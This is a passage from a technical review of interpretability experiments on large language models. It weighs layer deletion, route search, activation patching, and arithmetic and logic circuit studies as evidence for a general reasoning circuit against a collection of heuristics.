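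### What the successful routes have in common

A shared set of routes can work for many questions. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked routes by how many training and validation problems they solved, then ran the top 100 on new problems. At least one of the 100 gave the right answer for 71 percent of these, compared with 28 percent for the normal route. But you can't tell which of the 100 was right without already knowing the answer. Apart from the format repair in Qwen3-32B, no single edit solved clearly more problems than the normal route. Each edit helped with a different group of problems and hurt others.

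The search corrected near misses more often than other wrong answers. The researchers asked another language model to judge whether each wrong answer was related to the right one, for example close in value or off by a constant factor. The search found a valid route for 63.7 percent of the related answers and 40.6 percent of the unrelated ones. The researchers suggest that most routes slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached, rather than adding new reasoning. The "related" category was loose, however, and included 88 percent of the wrong answers.

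Many corrections were also fragile. When a successful route contained several edits, undoing one of them made the answer wrong again in 45 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could check only shortened routes that the search had already tried, and the search was more likely to extend routes that gave the right answer.

The clearest warning comes from MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Westerhoff and colleagues took 6,866 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong on the normal route but right on another, then shuffled the order of the options.

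| Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal route, all questions | 42.2% | 41.9% |
| Corrective routes, on the questions they had corrected | 94.2% | 17.7% |

Shuffling the answer options was enough for the intact model to correctly answer 21.3 percent of the questions it had previously gotten wrong. The corrective routes did worse than that, so most of them had led the model to the right letter rather than the right answer.

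A router trained on MMLU-Pro had the same weakness. For every question, it proposed the normal route and the same four alternatives, each of which skipped a block of four late layers. The model chose C 76 percent of the time without layers 20 to 23, and A 74 percent of the time without layers 28 to 31. At least one of the five routes gave the right answer for 62.5 percent of the questions. Combining the normal route's answer with the fixed guesses A, B, C and D included the right answer for 62.8 percent.

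### How much luck could explain

Luck can inflate these results even more than Ng's, because the search picks a route for each question separately and checks it against the known answer. If each route independently had a probability p of giving the right answer, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try had only a 1 percent chance (p) of giving the right answer, at least one of 200 tries would succeed 87 percent of the time. On a question with four options, ten random guesses would include the right answer 94 percent of the time. These figures overstate the effect because many real routes give the same answer, so they are not independent. However, many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as answers, which makes a lucky guess more likely.

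The 2025 results on ARC show signs of this. On the normal route, the six models scored between 24.8 and 76.0 percent on ARC's easier questions. After the search, all six scored exactly 95.8 percent, or 479 of the 500 questions. If the search revealed hidden ability, stronger models should have scored higher. More likely, the search found the right option for nearly every question, and the remaining 21 could not be scored as correct for any model.

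To rule out luck, researchers need a baseline with the same number of tries and the same access to the right answers, but with changes unrelated to the choice of layers. They could add random vectors to the residual stream, scaled to change the next-token probabilities as much as the edited routes do, or, more simply, sample 200 answers from the intact model. If either baseline corrected as many questions as the search, the routes would have no particular advantage. Comparing the search with random routes would only test whether the search picks routes better than chance.

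None of the three papers provides such a baseline for the full search. Li and colleagues compare the router's five best routes with five sampled answers, but they don't make a similar comparison for the search used to train the router. Westerhoff and colleagues come closest, with a test on new mathematics problems. Their five best fixed routes included a right answer 43 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for five sampled answers. The comparison is fair because they chose the routes using other problems, and it suggests that editing layers produces a somewhat more useful variety of answers than sampling does. But it gives little indication of how often 200 sampled answers would include a right one. They tested random routes only on MMLU-Pro, and only five at a time.

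### What the routes say about the two hypotheses

Li and colleagues conclude that the normal route captures only a narrow part of a model's "latent reasoning capacity". If that capacity were a general reasoning circuit that benefits from a second pass, repeating the same block should help with many problems. The reproduction found no such block, which is modest evidence against this version of the hypothesis. But the search limited blocks to four layers, so it could not repeat a seven-layer block like Ng's as a unit. The models also had almost no room to write out their reasoning.

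The results fit a collection of heuristics better than a general circuit. Skipping a layer could remove a misleading rule, and repeating one could give a useful rule more weight, so different edits would help with different problems. But random disturbances would also help with different problems, and without the baseline we can't tell which explanation is right.

A direct test would be to change the numbers or wording of a corrected problem and run the same route again. A route that removed a misleading rule should often work on the new version too, whereas one that produced the right answer by chance should not. Shuffling the answer options was a test of this kind, and most of the corrections failed it. Neither group ran such a test on the mathematics problems.

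## What closer study of neurons and attention heads has found

Deleting or moving a layer affects thousands of neurons and dozens of attention heads at once, so it can't show what any of them computes. To find out, researchers have looked inside the layers, using tasks small enough to trace, such as adding two numbers or applying one rule of logic. In arithmetic, they have found many narrow rules but also an addition mechanism used across several subjects. In logic, they have found attention heads that work in a fixed order. Few studies test whether a mechanism found in one task is also used in an unrelated one, as a general reasoning circuit would have to be.

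### Isolating an arithmetic circuit

The most detailed evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. They used four-token prompts with single-token answers, such as "226 − 68 =", so the model had to calculate each answer in one forward pass. They found the arithmetic circuit by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another.

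1. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of every attention head and feed-forward step.
2. They ran it on "226 − 68 =", but substituted the saved output of one component.
3. They measured how far the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose.
4. They repeated this for every component and averaged over many problems.

In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used in all four operations, each copying one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last token. The feed-forward steps did most of the remaining computation. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the residual stream only at the last token, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

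Patching single neurons showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues stress that the important neurons differ between operations, and report that roughly 45 percent of each operation's are unique to it. But their own measure of overlap suggests more sharing, since the neurons important to both of two operations make up, on average, 54 percent of those important to either. If the two sets are equal in size, the operations share about 70 percent of their important neurons.

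### Rules that respond to patterns in numbers

Nikankin and colleagues mapped each important neuron's activity over all pairs of numbers to see what it does. Most of the neurons' activity patterns matched one of a few types of rule.

- Range: a number or the result lies between two limits. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results from 150 to 180.
- Remainder: a number or the result leaves a given remainder, for example because it is even.
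- Digit pattern: certain digits have certain values, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- Identical numbers: both numbers are the same, which in subtraction raises the score of 0.
- Several results: the neuron favours a small set of unrelated answers. They defined this type only for division.

Overlapping rules can single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose three rules each add one point to every answer that fits it. The range rule below belongs to the layer 24 neuron, and the other two are invented examples of their types.

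| Candidate for 226 − 68 | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 170 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 177 | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Only 158 gets three points, whatever order the rules are applied in. Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. A real model has far more rules, so the right answer will often still score highest without one kind of rule.

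Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule. They counted a match when the rule covered at least 60 percent of the problems that activated the neuron most. This test is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. For example, "the first number is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron whose activations followed no pattern would score about 50 percent on that rule.

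A neuron whose rule depends on the result needs some information about that result. A rough difference between the two numbers is enough for it to respond to results from 150 to 180, but to respond to results that end in 8, it must either combine the last digits itself or receive them already combined. Some of these neurons may therefore be reading part of an answer that other components have worked out.

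### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by silencing neurons. When they silenced every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. For individual problems, they also silenced neurons whose rules fitted the problem, which hurt performance much more than silencing the same number of important neurons whose rules didn't fit.

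The heuristics hypothesis predicts these results. But the procedure sorted many of the neurons partly by how much they raised the score of the correct answer. Removing neurons that write the correct answer should lower accuracy under almost any theory of how the model finds that answer.

The evidence that the rules combine in no particular order is also indirect. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, but some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and write information for later layers to use, which requires some order.

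In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had slightly more neurons whose rules fit the problem, on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The errors were therefore not due to a shortage of rules.

The rules seem to develop gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. More of the final rules appeared as training went on. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rules' total contribution. Silencing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

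Mishra found that neurons' effects don't always add up as independent votes would. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, he removed 50 groups of 100 neurons and measured how well the model predicted its own written reasoning. Removing a whole group made predictions worse in 45 cases. But when he removed the same neurons one at a time and added up the effects, the total was an improvement in all 50 cases. These totals may be mostly measurement error, because the typical effect of one neuron was only about a quarter of the smallest effect he could measure reliably. He found reproducible effects only for groups of about 100 neurons or more.

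### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Heuristics also explain much of how models compare quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2.00 − 0 = −0.04

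where 0.01 and 1 are the lengths of a centimetre and a metre in metres. The numbers favour 110 cm and the units favour 1.2 m, which wins narrowly. The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then looked for simple formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in this preference each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

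| Information in the formula | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Rough size of each quantity on a common scale | 71% | 3% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

When two similar quantities are given in different units, the one with the larger number has the smaller unit, so the number and the unit are conflicting cues. The success of the last formula suggests that the model fairly consistently gives more weight to one cue instead of working out which outweighs the other.

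They also found directions in the residual stream that correspond to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Replacing both differences with values from other questions changed the model's answer as expected more often than replacing the two quantities' sizes on a common scale. This is weaker evidence for rough rules than it seems, because the two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model could compare numbers and units separately and still be exact.

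Sasaki and colleagues claim only that heuristics explain the behaviour better than unit conversion alone, and they don't rule out other explanations. Replacing the sizes on a common scale also worked better than chance, so there may be some exact computation alongside the heuristics. They repeated the tests with metric and imperial lengths and masses, but every question involved only a single comparison.

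### More regular ways to add

Other researchers have found that nearly the same set of models Nikankin and colleagues studied use more systematic methods for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four circles, with the positions repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this combined shape a helix.

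On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. A network could add the angles using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward steps of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into token scores. Removing the helix from a number's vector hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

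This method applies the same steps to every pair of numbers, unlike a rule that covers only one range. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles, and the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They accept that a model may use the Clock and other methods at once. They also tested the helix on five other tasks. It affected the answers in all five, but in three, including whole-number division, it captured less of what the model used than a general-purpose summary of the same vectors did.

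The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 could be active whenever the result ends in a particular digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a digit-pattern rule. They consider periodic features only part of a larger mechanism, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has the best evidence that different subjects share a mechanism. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February, rather than moving six places around the circle of 12 on which models represent months. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers copied internal activity between an ordinary sum and a calendar question, the answer changed predictably.

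*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this mechanism as 28 neurons in the feed-forward step of layer 18 and calls it a "truly general and reliable algorithm". If both groups number layers the same way, this may be the same feed-forward step that Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics, and the step may matter largely because it performs addition. All the tasks that share the mechanism involve addition, so it is general across subjects but not across kinds of reasoning.

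Models may not always reuse a circuit when the format of a problem changes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a previously identified circuit to predict whether a model can solve each arithmetic problem in another format. This prediction can work only if the model uses the circuit more on some problems than on others.

Models that write numbers one digit at a time may add differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs to know each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The columns to the right of the hundreds are worth

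14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6.

In the last layer, the vectors were arranged by column sum and varied smoothly with the value that determines the carry. Most errors occurred where this value was close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.02, the model carries 1 instead of 0 and the digit is off by one. This looks like a single procedure that works for every column but relies on a noisy estimate. However, the last layer's vectors mainly show what information the model has when it writes a digit, not how it computed that information. The experiments also covered only addition.

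### Ordered steps in logic

Logic puzzles give clearer evidence of steps that depend on each other. *A Implies B* (2024) studies Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on puzzles that share one template. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". To choose that first letter, it must find the right rule and then the right fact within one forward pass.

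The researchers changed the question from C to E and patched attention heads between the two versions. They found four groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B, and the table gives one example of each.

| Layer of the example head | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 19 | Finds the rule that the question is about |
| 23 | Copies information about that rule to the last token |
| 26 | Looks up the relevant fact |
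| 30 | Chooses the letter that starts the proof |

When only 13 heads worked normally and all the others were fixed at their values from the other version, the model kept 94 percent of its usual preference for the correct letter. Removing any one group of heads from this circuit reduced that to 17 percent or less. A general reasoning circuit needs this kind of chain.

The feed-forward steps mattered little here, except in the first layer, but they did most of the computation in arithmetic. This is evidence against one set of components doing all of a model's reasoning, although a general circuit could still use a separate mechanism for arithmetic.

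*A Implies B* tests reuse only within the same kind of puzzle. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the heads that find the rule and the heads that choose the answer work again when the model states the rule later in its proof. The researchers studied these two models only on rules with "or" and didn't test longer chains of reasoning. Gemma-2-27B had similar groups of heads, but it also had heads that respond to the words "and" and "or", and more of its steps ran in parallel.

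In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 11 rules of logic, using problems of one or two steps that the models had to answer immediately with "True" or "False". The researchers describe early "splitting" heads that attend to the commas between statements, middle "transmission" heads that gather information within a statement, and middle-to-late "fact-retrieval" heads that attend to the truth values given earlier. The models processed facts, logical expressions and questions in the same order across layers even when the prompt gave the expressions before the facts.

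These roles were clearest in Qwen3. In the 14-billion-parameter version, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74. Removing 64 transmission heads reduced it by 0.72, and removing 64 splitting heads reduced it by 0.39. Removing heads with no assigned role increased it by 0.04.

The separation was much weaker in the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from about 60 to 55 percent whichever role's heads the researchers removed, and removing more than eight heads made almost no further difference. But guessing scores 50 percent, so this model had little accuracy to lose. Mistral-7B did much worse even when they removed heads with no assigned role.

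The analysis also included only problems that a model solved both in the original version and with a fact changed. When the facts came first, Qwen3 solved both versions of about 75 percent of the problems, while Llama and Mistral did so for only 35 to 38 percent. The study covers much more of propositional logic than *A Implies B* does, but it doesn't test whether the same heads matter for other reasoning, and heads that attend to commas could be useful for almost any text.

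Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model represents a rule separately from the words it applies to. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat") from a layer's update, then tested it on sequences of entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The classifier worked best on middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify.

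In Gemma 3 12B, Zhang and colleagues also removed heads that, by their measure, combine information from several sources. This lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, while removing heads that mainly preserve information lowered it least. The middle layers therefore seem to contain information about patterns that carries over to new words. But recognising repeated words is a very simple kind of abstraction, and a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use to reason.

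### Separating recall from reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report that recall and reasoning depend on partly separate components, as a general reasoning circuit would require. Disabling the components they linked to recall lowered recall scores by 15 percent and reasoning scores by 2 percent. Disabling those they linked to reasoning lowered reasoning scores by 14 percent and recall scores by 3 percent. Disabling random components lowered both scores by 2 percent.

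The evidence is much weaker than these figures suggest. Fartale and colleagues claim a consistent pattern in Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral, but they describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B. They used 30 questions of each kind, so a fall of 15 percent is four or five questions. One of their examples of reasoning states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory.

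The study's results also fit poorly with its conclusion that deeper layers handle reasoning. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 17, 19 and 25 favoured recall. About three quarters of all attention heads counted as specialised in some way, which doesn't suggest a compact circuit.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that recall is easier to isolate than reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the heads they had linked to recall, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38 percent on recall questions but 75 percent on retrieval questions. Suppressing the heads linked to mathematical calculation or inference did less damage to those abilities, which suggests they are spread more widely across the model. This is consistent with Mishra's failure to isolate components specific to reasoning. The calculation result may have a simpler explanation, since suppressing attention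 heads leaves the feed-forward steps in place, and Nikankin and colleagues found that those steps do most of the arithmetic.

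## Whether layer experiments can decide between the hypotheses

Layer experiments alone can't settle whether a model reasons with a general circuit or a collection of heuristics. People have drawn four arguments from them, two for each side, and each relies on an assumption the experiments don't test.

| What happens | What the argument assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Models survive deletion and reordering of middle layers | A central circuit would fail under those edits | There is no central circuit |
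| Mathematics collapses when certain layers go | A layer that an ability needs is the part that performs it | Those layers are a reasoning circuit |
| Repeating a block raises scores on many tasks | Reasoning is the only thing those tasks share | The block is a general reasoner |
| Middle layers share a format but do different jobs | The steps of one procedure wouldn't look like that | The model is a collection of specialists |

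None of these assumptions holds in general, as a few tiny invented models can show.

### Surviving deletion with a general procedure

Models still do well on next-token prediction and multiple-choice tests after we remove or rearrange layers, but much less often on mathematics, so the argument against a central circuit starts from a premise that is only partly true. Even if a model kept all its scores whichever layer we deleted, it could still run one general procedure if it stored several copies of it.

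Take a six-layer model that works out the tens digit when adding two-digit numbers.

- Layers 1, 2 and 3 each check whether the units add up to 10 or more. If they do, each layer adds 1 to a "carry" slot in the residual stream.
- Layers 4, 5 and 6 each add the two tens digits, plus one if the slot holds 1 or more. Each then casts a vote for the result.

For 27 + 35, the units make 12, the slot reaches 3, and the last three layers vote for 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. If we delete any one layer, either the slot holds 2 or the answer gets two votes, and the model still outputs 6. Swapping neighbouring layers doesn't change the answer either, because the slot already holds 2 even if layer 4 runs before layer 3. This is true for every pair of numbers, so deleting layers one at a time would make no layer look important. Only deleting layers 1 to 3 together reveals the procedure. The model then answers 5, and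 it fails for every pair of units digits that produces a carry, which is 45 of the 100 possible pairs.

Work on self-repair suggests that real models have some of this duplication, and the amount may depend on training. Lad and colleagues found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia and offer two possible reasons, neither of which concerns how general the model's reasoning is. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. The other is that GPT-2's layers are smaller, so deleting one removes less.

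### Collapsing without a general procedure

Some layers are critical for mathematics, but that does not show that they do the reasoning. A model also needs its first layer for mathematics. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, deleted neighbouring pairs of layers from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, removing any one of three to five pairs more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text. Most of these pairs were at the start of the stack and are not generally considered a reasoning circuit.

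Narrow rules can collapse just as completely if each one needs another's output. Every entry in this three-layer model is a memorised fact.

| Layer | Which currency do you need at the Louvre? | Is 3 × 4 + 5 prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Louvre → Paris | 3 × 4 → 12 |
| 2 | Paris → France | 12 + 5 → 17 |
| 3 | France → euro | 17 → prime |

Without layer 2, layer 3 receives "Paris", for which it has no entry, and 12 instead of 17, so the model gets both answers wrong. Removing one layer thus causes errors on two unrelated subjects, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones, as we'd expect from a general reasoning circuit. But this model has no general procedure, and it would fail on any museum or sum missing from its tables. Deleting layers would never reveal this, but testing the model on new questions would reveal it at once.

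Deleting a layer does not distinguish a general circuit from a collection of heuristics, because a layer holds many mechanisms. Removing layer 2 removes both its geography and its arithmetic. In the real models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, arithmetic needed only a small share of each layer's neurons, so the rest could do unrelated work. A layer that is critical for both mathematics and programming might contain one mechanism that serves both, or a separate mechanism for each. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their deletion measurements "do not identify semantic circuits".

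Some of the damage from removing layers may not come from losing a procedure. Su and colleagues removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the pairs that did the least harm together, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.7 to 33.6. They then bridged each gap with a fixed matrix, fitted to the intact model's internal vectors without further training, and perplexity fell to 26.8. A fixed matrix applies the same transformation to every input, so it can't follow an if-then rule. Part of what the missing layers contributed was therefore fairly simple, at least on this kind of text. Results on mathematics could differ.

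### Gaining from repetition without a general reasoner

The evidence that repeating a block helps many tasks is weak, because most of the gains are small and few remain when models are compared at equal compute. Even a large gain on every benchmark would not establish that the model has a general reasoning circuit, because the benchmarks also all require the model to keep track of symbols and produce an answer that the scoring program can read.

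Narrow rules can benefit from a second pass too. Suppose one layer contains both "Louvre → Paris" and "Paris → France". Both rules read the residual stream when it contains only "Louvre", so the first pass adds "Paris" and it takes a second to add "France". Repeating the layer would help in the same way in every subject where it holds two linked facts. Judging by the model's outputs, this would look like a general reasoner improving its answer, but each gain would come from a different pair of memorised facts.

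This also undermines the earlier prediction, made for the simplest bag of heuristics, that repeating layers should bring no general gain. That prediction holds only when each rule contributes to the answer independently, without using the output of other rules.

### Two meanings of "specialist"

The observations behind the last argument are fairly well supported. Middle layers can often use one another's output out of order, and a model breaks down when copies of one layer replace the rest. But the word "specialist" is ambiguous, because a layer can specialise in one kind of question, as a narrow rule does, or in one step that every question needs.

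Long multiplication has specialised steps of the second sort. Multiplying digits, shifting the result and adding up the rows are different operations on the same notation, and together they make one general algorithm. The six-layer adder above is similar, since its two groups of layers do different jobs and pass information through one slot.

Evidence for the bag of heuristics would have to show that different layers handle different kinds of question, so that deleting different layers makes different questions fail. If the layers are steps in one procedure, the same questions should fail whichever layer is deleted. The existing results are mixed. Westerhoff and colleagues found that each route edit they tested helped with a different group of problems, while Nepal, Shrestha and their colleagues found layers that mattered for both mathematics and programming.

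### Deleting layers together

A single deletion measures what a layer contributes while all the others are still there. The interaction between two layers measures what that misses:

interaction = cost of deleting both − cost of deleting A − cost of deleting B

The harm from a deletion is measured here as the increase in prediction loss, which is used to calculate perplexity. If two layers contain copies of the same function, deleting either one alone does not increase the loss, but deleting both increases it a lot, so the interaction is positive. In the museum model, one deletion already ruins the answer and a second does no further harm, so the interaction is negative.

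Su and colleagues measured these interactions exhaustively, using about 53,000 models with layers removed. For two critical pairs of layers, the interaction was strongly negative, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. For the other pairs, it was positive between neighbouring layers, faded over roughly three to six layers, and was close to zero beyond about ten. It persisted when they replaced a layer with its average update instead of skipping it, and they conclude that it comes from lost computation.

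The positive interactions can arise without backup copies. Su and colleagues also show that, for small disturbances, the change in a model's predictions grows with the square of the disturbance. If two deletions each disturb the predictions by one unit in the same direction, the change is 1 for each deletion alone and 2² = 4 for both together. Because 4 is more than 1 + 1, the interaction is positive even though neither layer backs up the other.

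Layers interact strongly enough that ranking them one at a time is misleading. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding up the damage from removing each pair of layers alone misestimated the damage from removing them together by an average of 21 percent for two pairs and 50 percent for six. Removing the four pairs that did the least damage individually gave a perplexity 33 percent higher than the best possible choice of four pairs in that model, and 581 percent higher in Gemma-3-4B.

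Removing more of a model can even reduce the damage. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 3 8B in which one set of deletions raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 188.0, but removing still more brought it down to 24.4. One possible reason is that some layers normally correct their neighbours and do harm when those neighbours are gone.

Deletion can also give different results from activation patching, the method behind most of the circuit studies. Suppose a model's decision depends on whether the sum of two components' outputs is positive or negative. On question A each component contributes +2, and on question B each contributes −1. Deleting one component leaves totals of +2 and −1, so neither decision changes and both components look unnecessary. Copying one component's output from A into the run on B gives 2 − 1 = +1, which reverses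 the decision, so each component looks decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that neither measurement sets a limit on the other, at least in an idealised model where components simply add up. The theory's main predictions held in small transformers trained on an artificial task, though the additive model fitted less well where the components interacted strongly.

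### Heuristics all the way down

If heuristics can form chains, every procedure could be made of them. This is roughly the position of *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a model has learned from its training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics whose outputs later layers use, and a model generalises by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The post doesn't deny that models search or plan, but suggests that they do it with heuristics.

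Commenters objected that the heuristics theory fits any result. The author calls this the theory's biggest weakness, since anything can be broken down into heuristics if there are enough of them. But the author replies that the theory makes one riskier claim, that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they combine. The author guesses that a forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, which other language models could help to sort.

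One commenter answered that this doesn't follow, because a computer built from billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy. The commenter suggested making the idea a proper hypothesis by adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and influences fewer than five later ones. The author agreed that this would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted to do more experiments before choosing numbers. In reply to the logic gate comparison, the author expected automated tools to help and doubted that anyone would need to understand so many heuristics at once.

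The commenters have the stronger argument. Without limits, the theory is compatible with every result in the layer experiments, and with a general reasoning circuit, which would count as a well-organised set of heuristics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes falsifiability in its definition of an explanation in this field, and the unlimited version doesn't meet that standard. The limited version might, but its limits apply to individual heuristics, so deleting whole layers couldn't test them.

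The post favors the heuristics hypothesis, but it also points out that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures. Researchers will therefore find more evidence for heuristics whichever hypothesis is true.

### Memory and stepwise work in one model

A commenter on the post cited a study of ciphers as evidence that models do more than apply shallow rules. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW".

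These ciphers separate how common a task is from how hard it is. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. It's also the hardest, because a model can count in either direction and a shift of n therefore takes

min(n, 26 − n)

steps per letter. If every step succeeded 99 percent of the time, a model would decode 81 percent of seven-letter words at a shift of 3, but only 40 percent at 13. A model that relied on memory would do best at 13.

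The models showed both patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew and recovered as the shift approached 25, but it jumped at a shift of 13. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how probable the decoded word was.

GPT-4's written steps suggest a separate route that relies on memory. On improbable strings such as "xcbrouw", it wrote at least one wrong letter in its steps but still gave the right final answer in 19 of 100 cases at a shift of 13, compared with 1 of 100 at a shift of 4. GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but didn't apply it equally well in both formats.

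The post's author wasn't persuaded that the falling accuracy shows reasoning, because a model could have narrow rules such as "b → a" and "c → b" and chain only a limited number of them. The commenter replied that such a chain already counts as a solution that generalises. By then they mostly disagreed about terminology. Prabhakar and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results can't show what the steps consist of inside the network.

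### Procedures that run across many forward passes

A model that writes out its work can run a procedure with far more steps than the model has layers. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* cites earlier proofs that written reasoning can let language models simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

A model that writes out its steps could carry out a general algorithm even if each forward pass did little more than look up a memorised answer. In column addition, for example, the model needs the two digits and the carry for each column, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A model that had only memorised those cases could add numbers of any length, as long as it wrote down each digit and carry and went to the correct column next. Whether a researcher found heuristics or a general procedure would therefore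 depend on whether they studied one pass or the whole written calculation.

The written text seems to carry the intermediate results. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk for each, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached without any steps. Csordás and colleagues found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack considerably changed the prediction for the current token but hardly affected predictions for later tokens when the text stayed the same. Much of what those layers compute may therefore reach later passes only through the token the model writes.

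Tests such as GSM8K and AIME require many forward passes, but their scores don't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad step or from losing track of the procedure. Wang and colleagues report a case that looks like the latter. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then kept repeating the same statement about 17 instead of moving on. To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers could delete a layer only while the model writes certain tokens, or give the edited model the intact model's steps and let it finish.

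### Which models the experiments cover

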